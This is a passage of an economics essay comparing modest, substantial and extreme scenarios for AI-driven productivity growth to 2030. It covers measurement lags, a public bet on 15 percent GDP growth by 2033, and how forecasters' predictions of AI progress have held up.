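These figures come from a single model, in which people base their expectations on past patterns, not on what they believe AI will do. The small effect of the build-out itself is easier to trust, because it follows mostly from the import share. Trade data suggest this share may be even higher than Furman assumes. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, so AI has not set off a general investment boom.

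Furman also believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable and leaves them out of the estimate.

### Why small effects fit both a modest future and a large one

The three scenarios start from the same point. In mid-2026, AI can help with about 14 percent of work, and people use it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. Even if each use cuts costs by a quarter to a third, the effect on the whole economy is tiny. The next table applies the scenarios' growth curves and formulas to the years in between.

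| Gain in total factor productivity from AI | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

All three scenarios predict a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 percent by mid-2026, so finding a gain of that size would not favour any of them. Such a gain would also be nearly impossible to detect. The revision to a single quarter's productivity growth, from 3.6 to 4.9 percent at an annual rate, changed the level of output per hour by about 0.3 percent, as much as AI's whole contribution so far.

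The extreme scenario should be the first to be confirmed or rejected. It would add almost 3 percentage points to productivity growth between mid-2027 and mid-2028, an increase that would be hard to miss. The substantial scenario would add about 0.6 points, well within normal year-to-year variation. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI improves and spreads, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds that unrelated shocks could hide the early signals.

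The share of work done with AI would give an earlier warning than GDP. To reach its 2030 level, that share has to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 months in the substantial one and every nine or ten months in the extreme one. The starting value is uncertain because it is based partly on how people use a single AI system, Anthropic's Claude.

Official statistics may also record real gains late or not at all. Soto and colleagues point out that saving 10 percent of the time on one task does not save a firm 10 percent if the next step is the bottleneck. Statisticians often infer service output from revenue, so if AI lets an accountant do the same work for half the fee, measured output may fall unless they adjust correctly for the lower price. Measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies also lagged investment by years.

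Delays and measurement problems could keep a large effect out of the data, but that doesn't make a large future effect more likely, because the data would look the same if the effect were never coming. The data do count against the expectation that AI would have transformed the economy by now, since output in US businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

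### A bet on 15 percent growth

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms of a bet made in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if real US GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 that this will happen, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it won't.

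At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, or about 3 percent a year until the deadline. Twenty percent is very high for an event with no precedent in US history, and much higher than the 5 percent chance that superforecasters gave in 2022 to world growth above 15 percent in any year before 2100.

Only five people set the 20 percent figure, though, so it is not a market forecast. If the fast-growth side wins, it will collect in a much richer economy, where an extra $4 matters less to each winner than $1 does now. Someone who considered that would take the bet only if they thought fast growth was more than 20 percent likely. A believer in fast growth could also buy shares in AI companies.

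The extreme scenario would settle the bet by the start of 2030, with growth of about 16 percent per person in ordinary percentages. The substantial scenario would fall far short. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year is near the substantial scenario's 2030 growth rate, so Moll could win the bet even if AI had greatly changed the economy.

### How forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months mostly took between six and 18 months.

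Todd's forecasts were also too low. In a March 2025 article, he argued there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many critics accused him of believing company hype. The sources of progress he listed have kept working so far, but AI improved faster than he predicted for the end of 2026.

The most aggressive forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described AI systems that automate coding and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

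This record is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low probabilities of rapid growth, because those probabilities depend partly on how capable they expected AI to become. It is a much weaker reason to discount the views of economists who already assume very capable AI and expect slow adoption. Over the same 18 months, AI exceeded most predictions while productivity growth stayed close to its long-run average.

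In the scenario model, the same AI capability can raise productivity by very different amounts, depending on how much people use it and how much they save. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do every cognitive task in the economy, which goes beyond even the extreme scenario. If people use it for only a fifth of that work and save about a quarter of the cost each time, total productivity rises by about 2 percent. With the extreme scenario's adoption and savings, the gain is about 17 percent.
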